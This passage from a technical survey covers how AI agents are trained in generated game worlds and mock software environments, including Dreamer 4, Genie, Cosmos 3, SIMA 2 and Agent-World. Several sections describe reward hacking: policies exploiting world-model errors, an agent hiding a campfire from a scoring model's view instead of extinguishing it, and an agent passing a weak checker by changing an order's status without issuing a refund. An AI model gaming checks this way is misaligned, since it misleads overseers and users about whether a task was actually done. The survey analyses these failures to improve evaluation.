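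Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count all the web video that OpenAI gathered. OpenAI kept only about 70,000 hours of it for training, which makes the saving closer to 28-fold. VPT also learned from inferred actions and received no instructions about which task to attempt. A plain behaviour-cloning agent that was likewise given no instructions, but learned from the contractors' true actions, made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes. Part of Dreamer 4's lead over VPT therefore does not come from its world model.

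Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds from a fixed set of recordings, whereas earlier agents that found them had practised in the game. OpenAI's agent practised for 194,000 hours. Dreamer 3, the previous version, needed only 1,400 hours and no human recordings, but it used simplified crafting commands.

During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, beginning with mining logs and ending with mining a diamond, rather than working out the route itself. Its reward calculation would have made such a long plan almost impossible to learn, because each frame of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997. A reward 17 seconds away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can learn individual skills and chain them reliably when people supply the plan.

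In the same paper, Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the world model on all the video but gave it action labels for only 100 hours. They measured how closely its predictions matched real recordings kept out of training. On one standard measure of image similarity, those labels gave 85% of the improvement that labeling all the video gives over labeling none, and on another they gave the full improvement.

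A second version learned actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It saw the game's two other dimensions, an underworld of lava and a region of black towers, only in unlabelled video, but still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement there. To train a world model, a developer may need to record actions for far fewer hours of play than it films. However, all of this video came from the same contractor recordings, and web video is more varied.

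### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Unlike Dreamer 4's model, which generates one game, Google DeepMind's Genie models generate many kinds of world from a description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that its model runs at 24 frames a second in 720p, and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. In January 2026, Google opened a prototype built on the model to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

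Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. A user can change the weather, move the camera or add a character by typing while the world runs, and the model generates matching sound and speech. The Indian Express reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. Genie 3's worlds stayed generally consistent for several minutes, but its visual memory lasted only one, so the two-minute figure may describe how long something can stay out of view and still come back unchanged.

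Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still lists short sessions, imperfect copies of real places and difficulty with several independent agents as limitations. Visual details can shift and objects can fail to persist. These problems are more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around.

Google DeepMind presents robotics as an early application. In its example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This shows that Genie 4 can illustrate a plan, but training a robot's policy requires predicting the result of a particular motor command. A caption such as "pick up the pipette" omits the finger positions that determine whether the pipette slips. The company has also run its game-playing agent SIMA in worlds generated by Genie 3.

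Waymo, the self-driving car company, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a world model for driving simulation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia for this. Driving is a natural use for simulation because a developer can't safely stage a child running into traffic. But Waymo's adoption of Genie 3 is not evidence that its cars drive better after training in the simulation.

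A multiplayer model such as MIRA lets several people act in the same generated world. It has to account for everyone's actions and keep all their views consistent. If one player closes a door, the door must also be closed on every other player's screen. For studying how people behave toward each other, this ability matters more than sharper images.

### Cosmos 3 and the price of speed

NVIDIA released the general model Cosmos 3 in two sizes, with 16 billion and 64 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The standard version generates all the frames of a video clip together, using later frames to help draw earlier ones. It therefore can't serve as a practice world, where later frames depend on actions the agent hasn't chosen yet.

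NVIDIA's technical report, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), describes three models made from the smaller version that generate video in short chunks and accept new input between them. A Korean developers' forum has summarized the report in detail, in PyTorchKR's *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), and gives these figures:

| Model | Input | Frames per chunk | Speed |
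|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Bimanual | Movements of robot arms or of the camera | 8 | 48.1 frames a second on one GB300 processor |
| Sim-Transfer | Depth, outlines or similar images from a physics simulator | 4 | 15.85 frames a second on one GB200 processor |
| Sim-Auto | A simplified video of the road layout, and a map | 12 | 16.7 frames a second with seven cameras and lidar, on 16 GB200 processors |

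Sim-Bimanual generates its 30-frame video faster than the video plays. Sim-Auto runs in real time on one processor only if the car has a single camera. With seven cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, it is slower than real time even on 16 processors. Sim-Auto also generates frames in chunks of 12, so the policy receives new images only every 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 5.6 metres in that time.

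NVIDIA gained this speed by cutting the number of noise-removal steps, which reduced quality. Sim-Auto uses four steps per chunk, compared with 35 for Transfer-Auto, the slower model NVIDIA made it from. PyTorchKR reports that Sim-Auto does worse than Transfer-Auto on image quality, video quality and lidar accuracy. It also does worse than NVIDIA's previous generation on video quality and agreement between cameras.

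That last result is worrying for training, because a policy that combines cameras uses the differences between their views to judge distance. According to PyTorchKR, NVIDIA's report says that the models' fitness for training and evaluating policies needs separate validation. The published speeds and quality scores describe video, so another experiment would have to measure whether a policy succeeds on a real car or robot.

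### How generated worlds go wrong

The best-known failure is drift, in which small errors build up until the scene no longer follows from what came before. The model has to continue from its own slightly wrong frames, so its errors compound for the same reason they do in behaviour cloning.

Developers have two main remedies. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to past frames when the model runs, so that it relies less on the frames' fine detail. NVIDIA trains its interactive models partly on histories those models generated (O'Shei, 2026, *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*).

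A small calculation shows how quickly rare errors add up. Suppose a model runs at 24 frames a second and each frame has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error, independently of the others. A two-minute rollout has $24 \times 120 = 2{,}880$ frames, so the chance that it contains no error is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2880} \approx 0.75$$

About three quarters of two-minute rollouts would be free of errors, but only 24% of ten-minute rollouts and about one in 5,600 hour-long rollouts would be. To keep 99% of two-minute rollouts free of errors, the model could make only one error in about 287,000 frames. Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad frame makes the next more likely. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more rollouts error-free but damages the others more. Short practice runs like Dreamer 4's limit the harm, but the agent then depends on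 the value network's estimate of all reward after the run ends.

A model that generates frames only from recent frames keeps no separate record of what exists, so it loses anything that has been out of view for longer than its context, even when every frame looks perfect. According to heise online's *Genie 3*, GameNGen, a model of the shooting game Doom, loses track of unseen enemies and remaining ammunition after a few seconds. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, noted that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground in Oasis, a generated version of Minecraft, was enough to replace the whole world.

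Dreamer 4 has a context of 9.6 seconds, at least six times as long as any of the earlier Minecraft models that Hafner and colleagues compared. If a player puts a chest down and walks away for 15 seconds, the model has no record of the chest when the player returns. Training in such a world gives an agent no incentive to learn to go back for things.

Models also get contact between objects wrong. Whether a robot holds a cup or drops it can depend on a gap of a millimetre between finger and handle, which covers a few pixels at most. Those pixels have very little effect on a training objective that scores the whole image. Friction and weight don't appear in the image, so the model has to infer them from how objects move.

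Hafner and colleagues tested how well several Minecraft models handled interactions by asking a person to complete 16 tasks inside each one. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model, five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid. In Oasis, placing a few blocks often made a large structure appear that the person hadn't built. The researchers also trained their model on 180 hours of robot video, and people could steer the generated robot to pick up objects and flip a bowl. They did not test whether a policy trained in that model would work on a real robot.

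A policy can also learn to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly shows iron appearing whenever the player spins around, training will reward spinning. Even without such an obvious flaw, training favours policies whose success rates the model overestimates, as also happens with a physics simulator. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the model's estimates of their success rates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the model will overestimate the top-scoring policy's success rate by about 12.5 points. Reinforcement learning searches far more than 100 policies. A policy can also exploit errors in the reward network, which may score a badly drawn furnace as a finished one.

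Dreamer 4 has some protection against this. The penalty in its training objective keeps the policy close to human play, where the world model has seen the most data, and each practice run starts from a real moment. A larger penalty gives more protection but leaves the agent less room to improve on the human players. The policy may still have exploited the model's errors during practice, but the diamond result can't come from them, because the researchers measured it in Minecraft. Anyone presenting an agent trained this way should report its success rate in both the model and the original setting. A large drop from the first to the second suggests that the agent exploited the model's errors.

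### Checking a world that has no ground truth

The most serious objection to generated worlds is that they have no ground-truth state to check a rollout against, so people or another model must judge it. People are slow, and a model trained on the same videos may make the same errors as the world model. If a generated cup passes through the edge of a shelf and comes to rest on it, both models may treat this as a success. Further training would then reinforce a movement that would break a real cup.

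Regularly comparing the world model with real data addresses part of the objection. The developer runs the current policy in the real setting for a short time, gives the world model the same starting frames and actions, and compares its predictions with what happened. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the developer should compare frequencies over many runs, such as how often the cup slips in the real setting and in the model. The developer then adds the real recordings to the next round of training.

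Hafner and colleagues suggest correcting the world model with small amounts of data from real interaction as a promising next step. But each comparison between the model and the real environment covers only what the policy did at the time, and further training may lead the policy to behaviour nobody has checked. Collecting the data also requires some of the real practice that the world model was meant to replace.

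Another approach is to use an ordinary simulator for the physics and the learned model only for appearance. In NVIDIA's Sim-Transfer, the simulator computes where things are and when they touch, and the model turns the result into realistic video. The exact state remains available, so a reward checker can read the cup's position directly. O'Shei argues that this is far more reliable for validating a robot's policy than having a network predict the physics. His claim is plausible, but it is a judgment rather than a test result.

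The design still requires somebody to build the scene in the simulator. Any error in the simulator's friction remains, and the model might still draw a handle where the simulator has none. Google DeepMind uses "hybrid" for a different plan, reported by The Indian Express, in which language models and code supply the reasoning and Genie supplies the images. A language model that checks frames for consistency may catch a vanished door, but it is another learned model and doesn't provide ground truth.

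If the original game engine is available, a developer can use it to check the learned model. The developer saves a starting state, lets the policy act in the generated world, and replays the same actions in the engine. If the policy collected iron in one and nothing in the other, the generated rollout is wrong and should not be used for training. The comparison is fair only if the engine can reproduce the same chance events, such as where an animal wanders, or if the developer compares averages over many replays.

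Replaying every rollout would take as much engine time as training in the engine, so the developer would check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen rollouts replay without a mismatch, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of rollouts from that policy and model are wrong. This works for Minecraft, but no engine reproduces a real kitchen exactly, and a world invented from a sentence has no original engine.

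## Training an agent across many virtual worlds

Dreamer 4 learned one game from recordings of that game. An agent that must play games it has never seen needs skills that carry over from one game to another, so several developers now train a single policy in many virtual worlds. Google DeepMind has described how it built one such agent, SIMA 2, in enough detail to follow each step.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA, the predecessor of SIMA 2, as an agent that follows spoken-style instructions in many games instead of trying to get a high score in one. According to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the team focused on instructions that take less than about 10 seconds to carry out, such as "jump" or "go to your ship". Short skills are easier to reuse in other games, but a person had to break every longer task into steps. SIMA 2, which is built around a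 Gemini language model, can plan some of those steps itself.

### What the agent sees and controls

SIMA 2 receives 720p video frames, the user's instruction, and a history of recent frames and its own earlier text. It produces text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys. The text can also contain a reply to the user, or reasoning that the agent uses in later steps.

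The agent gets no information from the game's memory, which matters when comparing it with other agents. Language models have finished Pokémon games, but *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software around those models read facts such as which tiles are walkable directly from memory. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon that defeated Minecraft's final boss in about 27 hours. Those agents wrote programs for a library that controls the player, so they never had to aim a mouse. A fair comparison of success rates has to account for how much of the task each interface handled.

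Most commercial games also keep running while the agent computes its next action, so the SIMA Team built SIMA 2 from Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of this delay on four game benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games stopped pausing for it. Gamer, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters trained on gameplay, scored lower than Sol with the pauses but lost only 4.4 points without them, scoring 29.5.

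### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

SIMA 2 trained in ten environments. Seven were commercial games that Google DeepMind licensed for the purpose, including Goat Simulator 3 and Space Engineers, and three were research environments that expose their ground-truth state.

Recordings of people playing make up most of the gameplay data. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. These descriptions may not match what the player intended at the time, so the team also recorded people in pairs. One person watched the screen and gave live instructions, and the other carried them out. In these recordings, the instruction causes the action. The team then cut most of the material into short spans with one instruction each.

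Recordings of players contain very little reasoning or conversation, so the team created what it calls bridge data. It chose a relatively small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, add reasoning and dialogue that fitted what the player saw and did. Some examples show the player standing still after finishing, which teaches the agent to stop. Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning after the fact, and the player may have acted for other reasons. SIMA 2's running commentary is therefore weak evidence of why it acts.

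The team first trained the model with supervised learning on the recorded actions and the added text, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could verify. Contractors suggested some of these tasks after exploring random moments in the games. The team found others by running its verifiers over the human recordings to detect when somebody had completed a goal. It dropped any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit. All of this practice took place in the ten training environments, so the model had not seen the games reserved for testing.

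### What the base model lost

A model trained only on key presses can lose what it learned from ordinary text and images, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The weights that store its knowledge of chemistry, for example, also help produce its key presses, and the gameplay data doesn't penalize changes that damage that knowledge. The SIMA Team therefore mixed Gemini's pretraining data into the supervised stage, so that such changes would raise the training loss.

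The team calls this mixture crucial, but its comparison includes no agent trained without it. The agent still lost some ability. *SIMA 2* gives the following changes relative to the same Gemini model without game training:

| Test | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
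| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are percentages of the original score, so a model that scored 60 in mathematics would drop to about 51. The team describes the losses as minor, which is fair for an agent that plays games. But a developer who needs the agent to do mathematics or write code should measure those abilities again after training.

The team also tested Gemini without any game training. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Pro model completed 7.0%, so knowledge from the web was not enough to play. Another experiment combined the abilities of two models. Gemini Pro watched recent video at a slower pace and gave instructions to SIMA 2, and together they built a campfire from a diagram.

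### Results in familiar games

Developers have to test an agent like this by having it play, because when the team tested the first SIMA, how well it predicted a player's next key press was at most weakly related to its success beyond the most basic skills. The test also has to show that the agent is following the instruction. If the scene contains a knife, a carrot and a cutting board, an agent may cut the carrot whatever the user says, so a good test gives several different instructions from the same starting point.

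SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the training games, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for human players, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The players had experience of the games, but some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people often failed because they started slowly or their connection lagged. The team also tested people without time limits, and it is unclear whether the 71% was measured with or without them. SIMA 2 was weakest in combat tasks such as hunting a deer, which can require stalking it from downwind and then reacting in a split second.

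Every test began from a saved moment that was not in the training data, but the agent had already practised with the same menus, items and rules. The 65% therefore measures how well the agent handles new situations in familiar games.

### Results in unseen games

ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft were held out of training to test whether the agent can act when the graphics, menus and rules are all new. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each. On 50 kinds of Minecraft task, with 15 random starts per kind, the first SIMA completed two kinds and SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 2 may have completed some of those 26 on only a few of the 15 starts, so its success rate across all attempts may not be 52%.

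For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the game within two or three tasks. The main limit of the comparison is that a person is no longer a beginner after an hour, while SIMA 2 has a short memory and its weights don't change as it plays. The team warns against reading much into the comparison because people tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

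An agent's language model may already have learned about a game that the agent never trained on. The web has many Minecraft guides, and the team chose Minecraft partly to see whether Gemini's knowledge of it would help. ASKA is a cleaner test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game because it only became available in June 2024.

Ashok and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They asked leading models how to progress through several Pokémon games. The models knew nearly every step in the official games but less than 30% of the steps in two obscure fan-made games. The researchers then had the same agent, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, play both kinds of game. In Pokémon Red, it planned from the first frame to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, and it soon got its first Pokémon and beat its rival. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, it wandered around the starting town and never obtained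 a Pokémon.

### Which skills carry over

Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of data, the variety of worlds and the size of the model. More data improved results in the training worlds. Training in a wider variety of worlds improved results in related worlds but helped little in dissimilar ones. Early in training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped in almost every world. Later, they learned things about particular worlds that helped only in those worlds and similar ones.

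SIMA 2's results fit this pattern. ASKA has its own menus and rules, but like several of the training games, it involves gathering materials, crafting and building. The team also tried The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player clears slime with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions. It worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen, which depended as much on Gemini's ability to read as on practice in other games.

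Even the interface differs between games, because mouse sensitivity varies. *D2E* (2025) tested an inverse dynamics model on games it had not seen. The model estimated mouse movement much more accurately once it had a short sample of play from the new game. People similarly move the mouse around before starting a game to get used to its sensitivity.

Other developers also report that broad training helps. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent that was trained on more than 500 billion tokens and came close to the performance of first-time human players in unseen 3D web games. Luo and colleagues describe Game2Player, in which one agent adapted web games into 568 practice environments and other agents played them. Training on the resulting 307 hours of play raised a model's progress on a separate game benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%.

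These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the 52% improvement Magne and colleagues reported for NitroGen, which trained on each new game before the test. They are also stronger evidence than a high score on new quests in a familiar game. In Honkai: Star Rail, Gamer's success rate after reinforcement learning rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one new quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on another, but the agent had already learned the game's controls and rules.

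### Learning without human demonstrations

Recording people in every new game would be expensive, so the SIMA Team tested whether SIMA 2 could teach itself. The process is a loop:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current scene and proposes something the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. It deducts points for unnecessary actions.
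4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the new version starts again.

The task setter can also use the agent's scores to choose more tasks that exercise its weak skills. The team calibrated the scoring model on a small set of recordings, adjusting the model's prompt until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

The team first ran the loop in ASKA on a fixed list of tasks, without the task setter. SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. It had learned to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

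The team then added the task setter and let the agent practise more freely. In an hour of play with instructions from a person, the resulting agent advanced much further than the original SIMA 2, far enough to build a shelter.

SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes it had not practised in. This suggests that it learned something general about finding its way to an object, though Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds.

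### When the scoring model is wrong

The loop trains the agent to satisfy the scoring model, so the agent also learns any behavior that the model consistently accepts by mistake. Suppose the task is to put out a campfire. In 10% of attempts, the agent puts it out. In another 10%, it turns the camera so that the fire is out of view, and the scoring model accepts this too. The other 80% are obvious failures. If the agent trains by copying the accepted attempts, half of its next attempts will put out the fire and half will hide it. The measured success rate will rise from 20% to 100%, while the true rate will rise from 10% to 50%.

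Further rounds won't fix this. Let $c_n$ be the share of correct attempts after $n$ rounds and $w_n$ the share of attempts that are wrong but convincing. If the scoring model accepts a fraction $a_c$ of the correct ones and $a_w$ of the convincing ones, then

$$\frac{w_n}{c_n} = \frac{w_0}{c_0}\left(\frac{a_w}{a_c}\right)^n$$

The mixture stays at half and half if the model accepts hidden and extinguished fires at the same rate. If it accepts 90% of the hidden fires but 80% of the extinguished ones, perhaps because smoke confuses it, the agent puts out the fire in only about 24% of attempts after ten rounds.

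Random scoring errors do the most harm when a skill is new. If the agent succeeds in 2% of attempts and the scoring model accepts every success but also 5% of failures, about 71% of the accepted attempts are failures. The task setter can make this worse, because nothing prompts it to schedule more practice for a skill that the scoring model scores too highly.

The ASKA gains on the fixed list are open to this objection because the model that scored the training attempts also produced the final scores, including those of the human players. The shelter is better evidence, because the game's own state shows whether a shelter exists. The Genie 3 gains have no such support, because a generated world has no ground-truth state. A developer using this loop should have people judge a random sample of accepted attempts in every round. In a game with useful on-screen text, a program can check many more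 attempts.

### Self-improvement in GameBoyWorlds

Ashok and colleagues built a much tougher test of self-improvement. It uses ten Game Boy games, with 50 tasks per game, grouped into five pairs that each come from a single series. An agent may practise only in the first game of each pair, without demonstrations, manuals or game-specific rewards, and then takes the test in both games. Before any practice, the best of the five models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the 500 tasks. The other commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were also small versions, so the results don't show what the largest models could do.

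The researchers then applied three self-improvement methods to an open model, Gemma 4 31B, which had started at 40.7%.

The first was a learned world model, which predicted the next screen for each button so the agent could choose the best button. Its predictions were too inaccurate to be useful, and the completion rate fell by just over one percentage point.

Skill discovery, which closely resembles SIMA 2's loop, did far worse. The model proposed tasks, attempted them and judged whether it had succeeded. It then practised the tasks it had judged complete, starting each time from a slightly altered position, and the researchers trained it to imitate the attempts it had judged successful. Its completion rate fell to 22.6%. The rate fell from 36% to 4% in Pokémon Crystal, which the model had not practised, and from 38.8% to 8.2% even in Pokémon Red, which it had.

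Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model misjudged which attempts had succeeded, but fine-tuning may also have damaged abilities the model already had. The benchmark uses programs to check its test tasks, so someone could repeat the practice on tasks with similar checks. If the collapse disappeared, the model's misjudgments would be the likely cause.

The third method left the model's weights alone. A separate policy explored each training game and earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar screens:

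$$r = 1 - \max_i \operatorname{sim}(z, z_i)$$

Here $z$ is a compressed version of the current screen, $z_i$ are the screens already seen, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures their similarity. The language model then wrote a guide to the game based on the recordings that led to unusual screens. Its guide to the detective game Deja Vu included the rule that a player must select the eye icon before clicking on an object to inspect it.

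These guides raised completion in Bomberman Pocket from 72% to 88%, and in Sword of Hope 2, another unpractised game, from 66% to 72%. But they reduced it in Pokémon Crystal and both Deja Vu games. The overall rate rose from 40.7% to 41.5%, or about four tasks in 500, which is too small a change to count as an improvement. (The paper's "22%" gain for Bomberman Pocket is relative to the starting score.)

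SIMA 2 had several advantages over the model that collapsed. It had already learned to act from human recordings, its scoring model had been calibrated against people's preferences, and it was tested in ASKA, where it had practised. Google DeepMind's result shows the loop can work under those conditions. GameBoyWorlds gives developers good reason to keep the original model and compare every new version with it on tasks the agent did not score itself.

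### From games to the physical world

Google DeepMind presents SIMA 2 as a step towards robots. According to SiliconANGLE, DeepMind researcher Frederic Besse told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of what to do and control of its joints and wheels. The game results mainly concern high-level understanding, and show that an agent can interpret an instruction, search an unfamiliar place and recognize when it has arrived.

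An agent learns very little about physical control from these virtual worlds. In many games, one key press picks up an object, and the game controls the player's fingers, grip and balance. An agent can collect thousands of cups without learning how hard to squeeze one. The worlds from Genie 3 look like photographs, but SIMA 2 moved through them with the same keyboard and mouse controls, mostly on navigation tasks. The SIMA 2 team suggests that the agent might eventually operate a real robot through a keyboard and mouse, but another controller would have to do the walking and gripping.

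In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode". He finds the result interesting but says that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". An agent that succeeds in a difficult game may therefore still fail at a household task that seems simpler.

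To test this directly, researchers could take two copies of the same Gemini model, one with SIMA 2's game training and one without, train both on the same robot recordings, and compare them on the same physical tasks. If the copy with game training did better, or needed fewer recordings to do as well, it would have learned something from the games that is useful for controlling a robot.

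## Building mock software environments for language agents

A customer-service agent reads text and calls software tools, such as those for looking up an order or issuing a refund. Developers train it in a mock copy of that software, which consists of a database, tools that read and change it, a task, and a reward checker.

### One refund request

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop ordered a kettle for $40 and some mugs for $15. The kettle arrived cracked, and she wants a refund for the kettle only.

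The database has tables of customers, orders, payments and refunds. It contains her order and an older one she placed for another kettle, so the agent can make a realistic mistake.

The tools are short programs. One finds a customer's orders, one issues refunds, and one changes an order's status. When the agent calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount, the program checks that the customer paid at least that much, adds a row to the refunds table and returns a confirmation. The agent sees the tools' replies but never the tables.

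The task consists of the customer's message, the shop's rules (such as refunds within 30 days) and the starting contents of the database. A good agent looks up the customer's orders, picks the recent one, refunds $40 and tells her about the refund.

The checker then compares the database before and after the run. It should accept the run only if there is exactly one new refund, for $40, on the right order, and there are no unintended changes elsewhere. If it only tested whether the order's status reads "refunded", an agent could pass by changing the status without sending any money.

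Writing these environments by hand takes a lot of resources and covers few scenarios, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with a language model. They started with the tasks, because these determine which tables and tools an environment needs. The model then wrote the database, sample records, tools and checker. The system ran the generated code and sent any error message back to the model for another try, up to five times. The environments average 18.5 tables, 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. With GPT-5, all the stages together cost $57.09 per 100 samples, or about $0.57 per environment if each sample is one environment.

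An environment's code can run without errors and still contain bugs. Two language models reviewed 100 of these environments and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but the models judged 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible to complete. An agent gets no reward on an impossible task, even if it does everything right.

The environments also contain no requests the agent should refuse, and the training penalized replies that didn't call a tool in the required format. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why their 8-billion-parameter model did worse on a set of hallucination tests, where its score fell from 76.4 to 70.8. A mock shop should therefore include customers who ask for a refund after the deadline, for example on day 45.

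### How Agent-World makes environments and tasks

A language model invents the records in Wang and colleagues' environments. *Agent-World*, from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, argues that the web already holds plenty of more realistic structured data. Its system takes themes from descriptions of real tool servers, tool documentation and companies' product requirements. For each theme, an agent with a search engine and a browser collects matching data, stores it as a database and enlarges it over several rounds. A coding agent then writes the tools and tests for each one. After filtering, 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools remained.

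The filter keeps any tool that compiles and passes more than half of its tests. That threshold is low, since a refund tool that fails four out of ten tests could still be kept.

The system creates tasks in two ways. For sequential tasks, a language model rates how much each tool depends on every other, from 3 (it needs the other's output) to 1 (no connection). A random walk that favours higher ratings produces a plausible sequence, such as finding an order and then refunding it. The system runs the sequence, records the result as the correct answer, and has the model write a matching request. For tasks with loops or conditions, such as refunding every kettle from a faulty batch, the model writes the request first, then a program that solves it and another that checks answers.

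An agent then attempts every task five times, and the team keeps the tasks with at least two successful runs that agree. This removes impossible tasks and some that are just too hard for that agent. It is less reliable at catching wrong reference answers, because an agent that misreads the request the same way as the model that wrote it will reach the same wrong answer.

### How Agent-World trains its agents

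The team started with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It first trained them to imitate 40,000 runs by a ByteDance model, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the checker gives each attempt a reward $R_i$ of 0 or 1. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

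Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from that task.

After this training, the agent takes a fresh set of tasks in 100 environments, five from each of 20 categories. A diagnosis agent reads the logs of the trained agent's failures and writes instructions for new tasks that target its weaknesses. Training then continues on the new tasks.

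### What the training achieved

*Agent-World* reports results on 23 benchmarks. The main three are MCP-Mark, which uses services such as GitHub, Notion and a Postgres database; BFCL V4, a broad test of tool calling; and τ²-Bench, in which agents serve airline, retail and telecom customers played by a language model. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Agent-World-8B | Qwen3-14B | Agent-World-14B | GPT-5.2 High |
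|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark | 2.4 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 53.1 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 51.4 | 41.0 | 55.8 | 62.9 |
| τ²-Bench (mean of three areas) | 26.2 | 54.6 | 32.4 | 60.9 | 80.0 |

The paper reports 61.8 and 65.4 for its two models on τ²-Bench, but the scores it lists for the three areas average only 54.6 and 60.9. The gain is large either way. In the paper's table, GPT-5.2 scores four times as high as the larger model on MCP-Mark, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the models consistently beat strong proprietary ones.

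The team reports that Agent-World-8B beat Qwen3-8B on all seven web search and coding tests among the other 20 benchmarks, and that its performance in mathematics did not decline, unlike SIMA 2's. On Claw-Eval, a test of assistant work, it scored 30.5%, compared with 25.6% for Qwen3-8B.

These comparisons with Qwen3 reflect the effects of both imitating ByteDance's model and practising in the environments. The diagnosis rounds better isolate the effect of practice. Two rounds raised the 14B model's score on the Postgres part of MCP-Mark from 29.5% to 38.1% and its BFCL V4 score from 52.4% to 55.8%, with most of the gain in the first round.

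The team also varied the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four selected tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with half of that rise coming from a single test, web search, which went from 7.0% to 47.0%. The score with no environments appears to be that of plain Qwen3-8B, so the full rise includes the benefit of any training at all. The marked gains from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500 are better evidence that variety helps. Beyond 500 the gains shrank. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training on only 10 of their environments made the model much worse, probably because it overfitted, while 100 helped a great deal and 526 helped further. Such gains may partly reflect a larger number of tasks if tasks were added along with environments.

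### Using a language model as the environment

A developer can also skip the database and have a language model make up each tool's reply. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in five text environments that already exist as ordinary software, so they could compare the model's replies with the true ones. According to The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*, ALFWorld sets household tasks such as cooling a cup, SciWorld simulates a laboratory, TextWorld offers puzzles with some exploration, WebShop imitates a shopping site, and StableToolBench tests calls to software tools.

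The researchers recorded 40,000 runs of GPT-4o in each of ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 public examples. They then trained small models to predict the environment's next reply from the history and the latest action.

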